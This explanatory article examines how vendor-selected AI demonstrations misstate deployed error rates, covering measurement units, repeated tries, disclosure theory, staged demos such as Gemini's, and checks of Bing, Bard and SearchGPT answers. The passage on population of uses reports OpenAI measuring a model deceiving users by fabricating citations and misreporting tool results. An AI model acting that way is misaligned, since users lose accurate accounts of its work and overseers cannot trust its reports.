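# What Vendor-Chosen Demonstrations Reveal About the Reliability of Deployed AI Models

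## What a demonstration is and what an error rate measures

Companies that sell AI models usually introduce them with examples, such as a recorded video, a live session on stage, or a web page of prompts and answers. A demonstration, or showcase, is a set of outputs that the vendor chose to make public. Some demonstrations contain mistakes, and outsiders want to use those mistakes to estimate how often the product fails in ordinary use.

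Suppose a vendor shows twenty answers from a new assistant, and a reader who checks them finds that one is wrong. The displayed error rate, which is the share of wrong outputs in the demonstration, is 5%. A company thinking of buying the assistant wants to know how often it will be wrong for its own staff, so it needs the deployed error rate, which is the share of wrong outputs across the real use of the product.

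One error in twenty demonstrated answers doesn't establish a 5% error rate in deployment. The vendor may have run two thousand prompts and kept the twenty results it liked best, in which case the deployed rate could be far above 5%. Or it may have picked unusually hard prompts to impress specialists, in which case the model could do better on everyday questions than it did in the demonstration. The buyer's staff may also ask about a different subject, such as payroll when the demonstration was about travel. Even if the vendor had picked the twenty answers at random, they would be too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions) would run from about 0.1% to 25%.

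### The four parts of an error rate

The claim "The assistant has a 6% error rate" is incomplete. A complete version might be "In October, 6% of the answers that the September release gave to customers' tax questions, at default settings, contained at least one claim that a tax accountant judged false." This version specifies a unit (the answer), a population of uses (customers' tax questions), a standard of correctness (the accountant's judgement) and a product version with a date. Changing any of these changes the error rate, sometimes severalfold.

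An error rate depends on the unit counted, which may be a claim, an answer, a document or a completed task. Suppose each of the vendor's twenty answers makes ten factual claims, and a more careful reader finds ten false claims among the 200. The error rate per claim is 5%. For the same outputs, the error rate per answer is 50% if the false claims are in ten different answers, but 5% if they are all in one. Combining answers into larger units raises the rate further. If a buyer pastes ten answers into each document, and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of the documents will contain an error.

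Real figures show the same effect. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document for that model, OpenAI had another model check answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the results in both units.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
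|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 has a slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o when measured by claims and a slightly higher one when measured by responses, though both gaps may be noise. o3's responses held roughly nine claims each, so if each claim had independently had a 12.7% chance of being wrong, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one error. OpenAI found 22%. Part of the difference arises because the claim rate includes minor errors, while the response rate counts only major ones. The rest is probably because wrong claims tend to cluster in the same responses. In *MUCH* (2025), a test of small open models in several languages, 60.4% of answers contained a false claim, and about half of the claims in those answers were false.

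Clustering of errors within answers can also change how two products compare. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about a fixed set of documents. Google's NotebookLM gave 2 faulty answers out of 15 and ChatGPT gave 6 out of 15, a threefold difference. But NotebookLM's faulty answers averaged three hallucinations (statements without support in the documents), while ChatGPT's averaged one and a half. The totals are therefore about six and nine, a 1.5-fold difference. Neither ratio is very reliable with samples this small, but a vendor could honestly advertise either. Vendors have the same choice when they announce progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

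The population of uses matters at least as much. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.2 Thinking deceived users, for instance by fabricating citations or misreporting what a tool had returned, and published the results in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In real production traffic the rate was 1.6%. On prompts resembling traffic that had drawn deception from earlier models it was 5.4%. When testers asked about a scientific chart, removed the image and demanded a strictly formatted answer, it was 88.8%. (The chart test counted any attempt at an answer, so the standard shifted a little too.)

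Error rates also vary by task in ordinary use, though less widely. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 question-and-answer pairs from real conversations, but the rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and numbers and also 60% for those about dates and calendars. The models in those conversations are now old, so the variation between topics is more useful than the rates themselves, which are weak evidence about current products. An overall rate is an average weighted by the task mix, meaning the proportions in which kinds of task occur, and a payroll office that asks mostly about dates and sums has a different mix from the public's.

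An error rate depends on what counts as an error. Of the 251 faulty answers in that study, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's own input and 9 with earlier parts of the conversation. Someone who counted only factual conflicts would report an error rate of 19.6% instead of 31.4%.

Abstentions complicate error rates even more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to questions with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, where the model does not guess. It reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and the older o4-mini 24%, with no web access. But gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer to 26% of the questions and o4-mini to 75%, because the newer model abstained on about half of them and the older one on almost none. Errors as a share of attempted answers, which is also a defensible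 measure, come to roughly 54% and 76%.

Finally, an error rate depends on the product's version and settings, which a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does not specify. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, users of its coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions of models with the same names, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August models at the lowest reasoning setting, to match most usage, and its capability tests at the highest, to find an upper bound. Settings like these can matter as much as a new release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking were free of errors with a search tool and 88.0% without one. Switching search off therefore roughly doubled the share of answers with errors. Those tests used maximum reasoning effort in a research environment, whose output OpenAI warns may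 differ slightly from the product's.

Comparisons become outdated for the same reason. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), describes how Anthropic compared its new Claude 3 Opus with figures for GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions under the GPT-4 name. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks available for both.

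### Capability, average accuracy and consistency

Even with all four parts fixed, "how good is it?" can mean several things, because most AI models give different outputs when run twice on the same prompt. Capability means that at least one attempt at a task succeeds. Average accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, and for outputs that are simply right or wrong it equals one minus the error rate. Consistency, in the sense that matters to a buyer, means that every attempt succeeds. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), uses these three measures with three attempts per task. Scores were two to three times higher when only one attempt had to pass than when all three did.

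If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and all *k* succeed with probability *p*^*k*. For a task that goes right half the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%, and the chance of five successes is 3%. A vendor that films five attempts and publishes the best one will therefore nearly always have a success to show, even though a customer's single attempt fails half the time.

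In practice, the gap between a demonstration and an error rate can be very large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, every model tried each of 507 simulated business tasks twenty times.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, so a showcase of its best attempts would have made it look nearly flawless. But its estimated chance of solving a task twenty times out of twenty averaged only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average accuracy, at 58.31%, and second on consistency, at 46.89%.

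Consistency is hard to estimate from a small number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and puts the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience at 2.2%. That figure is the share of all possible groups of eight from those ten trials that contain no failure (1 in 45). If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the chance would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. Ten trials are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even a perfect record does not establish that the true probability of success is exactly one.

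Average accuracy also does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. Two assistants can both be right 90% of the time, while one always fails on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, and the other fails on a tenth of its attempts at every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates them. The measure is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The assistant with fixed weak spots scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. A product that always failed would also score 1, so the measure needs to be read alongside accuracy. The buyer can keep the predictable assistant away from the tasks it fails, but has to check everything the erratic one produces. A vendor can easily hide either weakness in a demonstration by leaving out the bad tasks or recording another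 take.

Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their definition of reliability includes consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its failures.

### Who chose the items, and who graded them

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the way someone chooses items is related to what they want to measure. If a marketing team prefers correct answers, the share of errors among its chosen answers will be too low, and choosing two thousand answers that way instead of twenty will not remove the bias. Random sampling avoids this by leaving the choice to chance. The sampler fixes a sampling frame, which is the list or stream of items to draw from, and gives every item in it a known, non-zero chance of selection. The error rate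 in the sample can still differ from the rate in the whole frame by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

Evidence about an AI product's errors comes in four kinds, depending on who chose the items and who decided which outputs were wrong.

In an ordinary demonstration, the vendor chooses the prompts and outputs, and has normally judged the outputs good enough to show, though some launches have included visible mistakes. Vendors can also choose which tests to report. Chan notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Selection can also raise an error rate. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, and it expects error rates there to be "much higher than the true error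 rates in production". Such a set is good for comparing two models on hard cases, but it is no better than a set of vendor-picked successes for estimating the error rate in deployment.

In a vendor-run random sample, the vendor picks the items at random but grades them itself. OpenAI did this for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the results for violations of its content rules. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns. When OpenAI applied the same method to the older GPT-5.5, the estimated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. This is much stronger evidence than a showcase, and only a company with access to the logs could have produced it. Still, the sample excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their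 data for model improvement, as well as conversations with images or other media, and outsiders have to trust the labelling.

In outsider-picked tests, people independent of the vendor choose the questions and grade the answers, so the vendor cannot pick flattering items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, has launched independent evaluations on blind datasets, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But the tester's questions may differ from a customer's. NIST has published statistical guidance on a related gap. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy only covers questions like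 those in the test, which may not resemble the ones a payroll office asks.

The buyer comes closest to learning what they wanted to know when someone independent of the vendor draws outputs at random from real use and has them graded to a stated standard. Conversations that users choose to share are not an adequate substitute, because those users may use the product differently from people who don't share theirs. The main obstacle is access, since the vendor holds the records of what all its customers asked, but a buyer does have its own records. A company that has tried the assistant for a month can number the 4,000 answers its staff received, draw 200 at random and pay an accountant to check them. The result would be a poor guide to other customers' error rates, but it would estimate the rate for that company's own questions on the version its staff used.

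## Finding out how the examples were chosen

A company still deciding whether to buy an assistant has no records of its own to sample, but it can try to find out how the vendor chose the examples in its showcase. It can't tell from the answers alone whether the vendor fixed the questions in advance and ran each one once, or kept the best of a much larger number of results.

### Where selection enters

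A vendor makes several choices between thinking of an example and publishing it. Most of these choices lower the error rate in the published examples, but a few can raise it.

The vendor first chooses the tasks. Choosing ones the model handles well lowers the displayed failure rate, and choosing unusually hard ones raises it. Outsiders can look for missing tasks and ask about them, for example if last year's launch page showed the product working on spreadsheets and this year's doesn't. It also helps to ask who wrote the list of tasks, and whether they finished it before anyone saw an output.

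The employee who then writes the prompt can rephrase it until the model gives a good answer, while a customer usually types one version in a hurry. Rephrasing lowers the error rate shown in the demonstration, and the effect can be large enough to matter when comparing models. Chan describes how OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, after prompting the model to reason in steps. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the prompting method used for the other models, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. Outsiders can ask for the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, then paste it into the product and try a few rewordings.

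People may also help the model or edit its output. Cutting a failed step from a video or a false sentence from an answer lowers the displayed error rate. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) includes hidden human labour among its pitfalls, along with repeating a company's own terms for what its product does. Signs of editing include jump cuts and small print about speed or length. Readers can check by asking for the raw transcript or the uncut recording.

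The model in the showcase may not be the one that customers get. A vendor can give it more computing time, extra tools or a larger budget than an ordinary subscription includes, which tends to lower the displayed failure rate. The showcase can also overstate failures if the vendor recorded the examples on an early version and fixed some faults before release. Outsiders should ask for the version, date and settings, and whether a customer can buy the same configuration.

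Finally, the vendor reviews the results and chooses which to publish. This lowers the displayed error rate only to the extent that the reviewers notice mistakes. If they choose the most fluent or striking outputs, they may still publish errors. A live demonstration removes this last choice because the vendor commits to showing the output before seeing it, but the vendor may have rehearsed the same prompt many times. The selection ratio, used later to calculate error rates, expresses the strength of all this screening as a single number.

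### Repeated tries

The number of tries can have a large effect, which outsiders can calculate with the formula given earlier. The chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of success on each try. If *p* = 0.3 and *N* = 10, this is about 97%.

Suppose a vendor shows a model succeeding at all eight of eight tasks. The table gives the chance of this for a model with a 30% success rate. The last column gives the success rates so low that the vendor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding a success for every task.

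| Tries per task | Chance of a success on one task (*p* = 30%) | Chance of a success on all eight (*p* = 30%) | Success rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.007% | below 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | below 11% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | below 1.2% |

So the same eight successes are strong evidence of a fairly reliable model if they were first tries, but almost no evidence if the vendor tried each task a hundred times. An outsider needs the attempt count, meaning the number of tasks and tries, including those the vendor left out.

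An outsider with access to the product can also test for selection directly by running each of the eight published prompts ten or twenty times. If only about 30% of those runs succeed, the chance of all eight prompts succeeding on the vendor's first try is about 1 in 15,000. Either the vendor selected the examples, or it used a different model or different settings.

The formula assumes that every task has the same *p*, which is rarely true. A model with an average success rate of 30% might always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the other seven. Retrying a failed task would then never help, and the vendor would have to choose a different task to get a success. An attempt count that covers only the tasks shown is therefore incomplete, because a vendor could truthfully label every example "first try" after dropping the tasks on which the first try failed.

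### The labels on GPT-2's samples

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of how it chose its examples when it announced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) presented samples of the model's writing, each continuing a prompt written by a person. OpenAI said that a good sample usually took "a few tries", and that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings* but could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

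OpenAI also labelled each of the eight main samples with its number of tries. Three were first tries and one was a second try. The others took 5, 10, 25 and 25. That makes 70 tries for eight samples, so if OpenAI stopped each time at the first output it liked, about 11% of the outputs were good enough to show. The figure is much lower than "half the time" because three difficult prompts account for 60 of the 70 tries. One of them asked for an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy. (If "25 tries" meant the best of 25 instead of the first good one, the labels would tell us less about the success rate.)

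The labels don't cover how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI admitted this in a footnote, where it called its hand-picking of samples "meta-cherry-picking" and judged the results "not too unrepresentative". Three months later it released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting. These included outputs from the largest model, which OpenAI was still withholding, so researchers could count that model's failures even though they couldn't run it.

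OpenAI selected these samples for coherent prose, and they still contain factual errors. The best-known sample, which took ten tries, describes "four-horned" unicorns. The essay on the American Civil War, which took five, credits Thomas Jefferson with a remark about the Constitution that John Adams wrote. Because the samples were screened much less for factual errors than for clumsy or incoherent writing, the selection would distort a factual error rate computed from them less than a rate of bad writing.

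### The Gemini video

Google's December 2023 launch video for its Gemini model is a good example of staging that most viewers could not detect. A person talks, draws and holds up objects, and Gemini appears to watch and answer aloud in real time. A footnote, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, mentioned reduced latency and shortened outputs. But the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, not live video and speech.

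Some of those prompts contained help that viewers didn't see. In one scene, Gemini follows a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Google had told Gemini where the ball started and shown it images of the swaps. In another, the person lays down a world map and asks for an idea for a game, and Gemini appears to invent one in which it gives clues about a country. According to the BBC, Google had typed out the rules and supplied examples of a right and a wrong answer.

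Google did publish these details, in a blog post on the same day as the video. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's assistant products, defended the video at a conference, saying that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" (Fortune, 2023). That may be true of the responses, but it is hard to reconcile with the map scene, where viewers heard a different request from the one that produced the game.

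Counting the mistakes in the video would have measured Gemini's errors on selected still images with written hints. It would not have shown how often the model failed on live speech and video, because none of the examples involved either. The altered inputs may matter more here than the selection of outputs, and a label giving the number of tries would not have fixed the problem.

### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

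Vendors now tend to disclose more about how they ran benchmarks than about how they picked examples. When Anthropic announced Claude 4 in May 2025, it gave two scores for Claude Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix. The ordinary score was 72.5%, and the score with extra computing was 79.4%. Anthropic explained that for the higher score, the model made several attempts in parallel, the company's software discarded those that broke existing tests, and a scoring model picked the best of the rest. This selection removed about a quarter of the errors. But it didn't use the benchmark's hidden answers, so a customer willing to pay for the extra attempts could do something similar.

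OpenAI's notes on reasoning effort for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, described earlier, are similar disclosures. The worked examples and videos in launch announcements seldom have labels like GPT-2's, though these would add only a few words. Disclosure has become more important in mathematics, where the meaning of OpenAI's published results depends partly on how many problems it tried.

### What a vendor's silence implies

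Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when a buyer asks for information such as the attempt count or the error rate and the vendor declines to give it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor watching a company's "impressive demonstration of its new technology".

The central argument, which economists call unravelling, dates from 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose five vendors have products with error rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and each knows its own rate and can prove it. If all five stay silent, buyers will assume the average, about 15%. The three best vendors would gain by disclosing, so they do. The average among the silent is now 30%, so the 20% vendor discloses too. Only the worst vendor is left, and buyers who follow the reasoning will assume that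 any silent vendor has an error rate of 40%.

The argument depends on several assumptions: the vendor knows its error rate, buyers know that it knows, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers can check what is disclosed and do work through the reasoning. Some of these are doubtful for AI products. In particular, outsiders can rarely verify how many attempts a vendor made, so they usually can't tell an honest claim of "first try" from a dishonest one.

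Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use against them. One answer economists have taken from his work is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information. Similarly, a vendor that doesn't report a number might be hiding a bad result or might never have measured it.

A small calculation shows how much cover this provides. Suppose error rates are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and buyers know that half of all vendors have measured theirs. In equilibrium, vendors that know their rate is below about 23% disclose it. Those with higher rates stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from vendors that never measured. Buyers should therefore expect a silent vendor's error rate to be about 23%, only slightly above the overall average of 20%. If 90% of vendors have measured, this rises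 to about 30%. It reaches 40%, the full unravelling result, only when all vendors have measured.

Silence about error rates should therefore count more against a large company than against a small one. OpenAI has shown that it can sample its own traffic and estimate how often rare violations occur, so it can't easily claim not to know how often common errors occur. A start-up with six employees might not know. But even a start-up usually knows whether it ran a prompt once or thirty times before filming it, so silence about the number of attempts is harder to excuse.

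### Whether people draw the inference

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the basic argument in a laboratory. A sender privately learned a number from one to five and could either reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers from accurate ones. In theory, senders should reveal every number above one. In the experiment, they revealed high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers.

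That experiment tested whether people notice missing information. With a showcase, the problem is usually different, because viewers do see something and must allow for how the vendor picked it. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied both problems with 414 students in New York. Each round began with a red or a yellow urn, equally likely. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A and 10% the letter D, while in the yellow urn those proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls from it, and could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders again wanted a high guess and receivers an accurate one. Everyone knew whether the sender was choosing from ten balls, fifty, or only as many as could be shown.

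Most senders showed their best balls, and receivers allowed for this, but not enough. When a sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is almost exactly right for an unselected ball (45/55). When the sender had fifty balls to choose from, receivers lowered their guess to 64%. But fifty draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball available, an A would have meant almost nothing, and the right guess would have been about 50%. Some senders held back misleading balls, which made an A slightly more informative, but guesses in this version were still about 10 points too high on average.

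Receivers made mistakes of similar size when the sender showed nothing, about 10 points in the one-ball version and 15 in the three-ball version. But senders with plenty of balls rarely showed nothing, so selection caused more error overall. A rule forcing senders to show their full allowance would have changed little, because those with ten or fifty balls already showed at least 95% of it.

When the sender had ten balls to choose from, showing three instead of one helped the receiver: the correlation between the true colour and the receiver's guess rose from 0.26 to 0.62. When the sender had fifty, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a drop that could be chance. A buyer who asks a vendor for more examples should therefore expect to learn much only if the examples make up a decent share of the attempts.

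Unlike people watching a product launch, these receivers knew the size of the pool and saw the truth after each of 30 rounds. A launch audience may well discount the evidence even less, though students guessing about urns are an imperfect stand-in for corporate buyers. In a related experiment, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, one player acted as a researcher who could manipulate the selection of a sample, and another as an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result. The researcher always benefited from being able to manipulate the selection.

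### When selected examples are more informative than random ones

Selected evidence can be more informative than random evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen compared the best results from a larger pool with the same number of results drawn at random. Which set is more informative depends on how the results are distributed. If they are normally distributed (in a bell curve) around a product's true quality, the selected results are more informative, provided the observer knows about the selection and corrects for it.

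Suppose a vendor scores each output for quality, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. One random output then gives an estimate of the product's average that is typically within about 10 points. The best of ten outputs will typically score about 15 points above the average, but its score varies less between batches, with a standard deviation of about 6. An outsider who knows it was the best of ten can subtract 15 points and get an estimate about as precise as the average of three random outputs. Without the pool size, the outsider wouldn't know how much to subtract, since the right amount is about 25 points for the best of a hundred and zero for a single unselected output.

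The benefit mostly disappears when outputs are simply right or wrong. One correct answer looks like any other, and nearly every product can get at least one answer right in ten tries. Farina and colleagues show that when outcomes are of this kind, or fall into a fixed set of grades, selected evidence becomes worthless as the pool grows without limit.

However, a mistake can be more informative when the vendor chose which example to show. Suppose a vendor makes ten tries at a task, checks them all competently, and still shows a wrong answer because it had no right one. A model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and a model with a 30% success rate only about 3% of the time. The weaker model is about 21 times as likely to end up showing a wrong answer. If the vendor had made a single try, it would be only 1.4 times as likely. But it is hard to know whether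 the vendor really checked. An error may have been shown just because nobody noticed it, as probably happened with the four-horned unicorns.

### Legal limits on staged demonstrations

In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered television commercials in which a shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it clean at once. The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The Court sided with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and held that the undisclosed mock-up would be deceptive even if the cream could do what the advertisement claimed, because viewers thought they were seeing the proof for themselves. The Court said an advertiser may still use mashed potato as a stand-in for ice cream under hot studio lights, as long as it doesn't offer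 the potato as proof of the ice cream's quality.

By that reasoning, an AI vendor takes a larger risk by presenting a re-enactment as a test than as an illustration. The ruling doesn't settle how many failed tries a vendor may leave out when the successful one is real.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, and that independent testing on general text put its accuracy at 53%. Under an order that became final in August 2025, the company may not make claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence for them. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, but it is still a clear example of a vendor facing legal action over task mix. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned reporters about the same problem in 2022, citing a crime-prediction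 algorithm that the press described as 90% accurate without explaining what the figure meant.

### What to ask the vendor for

The requests below are roughly ordered by how much the answer would narrow an outsider's estimate. They matter most before a product goes on sale, because after that an outsider can run some of the checks directly.

1. All the outputs from the run that produced the examples, or a random sample of them along with the total number. This removes the effect of choosing among tries and leaves only the choice of tasks and the conditions of the run.
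2. The attempt count, including abandoned tasks, and whether the vendor kept the first acceptable output or the best one. For eight successes out of eight, this can move the lowest plausible success rate from about 1% to 69%.
3. The full list of tasks that the vendor considered, with the date on which it fixed the list. A list that an outsider wrote, or that the vendor published before the run, is better still.
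4. The exact inputs and unedited outputs, with a note of any human help. This would come first for a video like Gemini's, where the audience could not see what the model had received.
5. The model version, settings and tools, and whether customers get the same ones. This is last because a customer with access to the product can rerun the prompts and see whether the results hold up.

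## Checking the examples and classifying their mistakes

While waiting for the vendor's answers, an outsider can check the published examples to work out the displayed error rate. Counting only the mistakes that stand out will probably give a figure that is too low.

### How to check an example

The checker should set the standard before looking for errors. This means deciding what unit to count, how far off a figure can be before it is wrong, and how to treat claims that no source supports. People who make these choices after seeing the outputs may lean towards the result they expected, and the choice of standard can change the count a lot (see the section on grading).

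The next step is to split each output into claims that a source could confirm or contradict, and to check each claim against the best source available. For a company's profits, that is the company's own report rather than a news story about it. If the model cited a source, the checker should record separately whether the claim is true and whether the cited source supports it. Two people should do this independently and compare their lists only when both have finished.

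Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence in the output to check. Before reading the model's answer, reviewers can list what a good answer should mention. Otherwise they will notice a gap only if they already know the subject.

### Bing's financial figures

Microsoft demonstrated a new chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. An executive asked it for the key takeaways from the latest earnings report of Gap, a clothing company. Bing replied with a list of figures, some of them "adjusted" to leave out certain unusual costs. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, compared Bing's figures with the report and published the results six days later in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023).

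| Claim in Bing's answer | What Brereton found in Gap's report |
|---|---|
| Net sales of $4.04 billion | Correct |
| Net sales up 2% | Correct |
| Comparable sales up 1% | Correct |
| Adjusted gross margin of 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% is the unadjusted figure) |
| Merchandise margin down 3.7 points | Down 4.8 points, if adjusted |
| Adjusted operating margin of 5.9% | 3.9% (unadjusted 4.6%) |
| Adjusted earnings of $0.42 per share | $0.71 (unadjusted $0.77) |
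| Sales forecast to grow by a low double-digit percentage | Forecast to fall by a mid-single-digit percentage |
| Operating margin forecast at about 7% | No such forecast |
| Earnings forecast at $1.60 to $1.75 per share | No such forecast |

Three of the ten claims are right, five are wrong and two have no support in the report. The output is therefore wrong if the checker grades it as one answer, while the error rate per claim is 50%, or 70% if unsupported claims count as errors. The rate could also be 40%, because Bing's sentence doesn't make clear whether the merchandise margin was meant to be adjusted.

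Bing also compared Gap with Lululemon and gave Lululemon's operating margin as 20.7%. Brereton puts the true figure at 19%, while *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) gives an adjusted figure of 19.4%. Bing was wrong by either figure, but if it had answered 19.4%, one checker might have marked it right and the other wrong.

Other parts of the same demonstration are harder to classify. Bing said that a handheld vacuum cleaner was noisy and had a short cord, and cited an article. Brereton found that the article mentioned neither problem and that the product had no cord, so he called the information made up. According to a note in his post, however, another version with the same name does have a cord and may be noisy. The cited article did not support Bing's claims, but they may have been true of the other version. A second checker could have pointed this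 version out before publication.

Bing made an error of omission when it suggested nightlife in Mexico City. It described a bar called El Almacén as rustic and charming without mentioning that it is a gay bar, which Brereton considered very relevant. Someone who checked only the sentences Bing wrote might have marked the description correct.

Finding the financial errors took no special expertise, but the wrong figures looked plausible, and a viewer had to check them against Gap's public report to spot the mistakes. Brereton was not looking for errors at first, according to *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, a CNBC report. Gordon suggests that fluent, conversational answers make people trust chatbots too readily, so mistakes at a public event can go unnoticed for days.

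### Bard's telescope and SearchGPT's festival

Google's error in the same week came to light much faster. An advertisement on Twitter showed its chatbot Bard answering a question about what discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard said that the telescope took the first pictures of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system. *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (Coulter, 2023), the Reuters article that first reported the mistake, explained that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such picture in 2004. Google's shares then fell by nearly 8% (Fortune, 2023).

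The claim was easy to check, but a viewer who knew little about astronomy had little reason to doubt it. Social media users pointed out that Google could have caught the mistake with a Google search, according to OPB's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023).

Some of the corrections were also wrong. A week later, Gordon wrote that Bard had called the telescope the first to discover an exoplanet, and that the Very Large Telescope had made the first discovery in 2004. But Bard's claim was about pictures, and astronomers had already detected exoplanets by other methods in the 1990s. Checkers should work from the exact words of the output, and someone should check their corrections.

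In July 2024, OpenAI announced SearchGPT, a prototype search tool, with a recorded video about 30 seconds long. A user searched for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. The first result was An Appalachian Summer Festival, listed as running from July 29 to August 16. On the day of the announcement, The Atlantic's *OopsGPT* (2024) reported that the festival had started on June 29 and would hold its last concert on July 27. SearchGPT had given the dates when the box office would be closed. The reporter confirmed this with the box office.

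This error was harder to notice than Bard's because the dates were real. A hurried checker who searched the festival's information for "July 29" would probably have found it and stopped checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's SearchGPT demo fail* argues that such errors are hard to detect, since they keep getting into official presentations.

The festival error could be counted as one mistake or two, because a single misreading produced both the wrong dates and the inclusion of a festival that did not belong in a list for August. Another festival on the list takes place in Asheville, a two-hour drive from Boone. The Atlantic said that the other results seemed to be correct, which is weaker evidence than the phone call or email that settled the first one. A checker can record that difference by marking claims as "confirmed", "wrong" or "not fully checked".

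### Mistakes that the model didn't make

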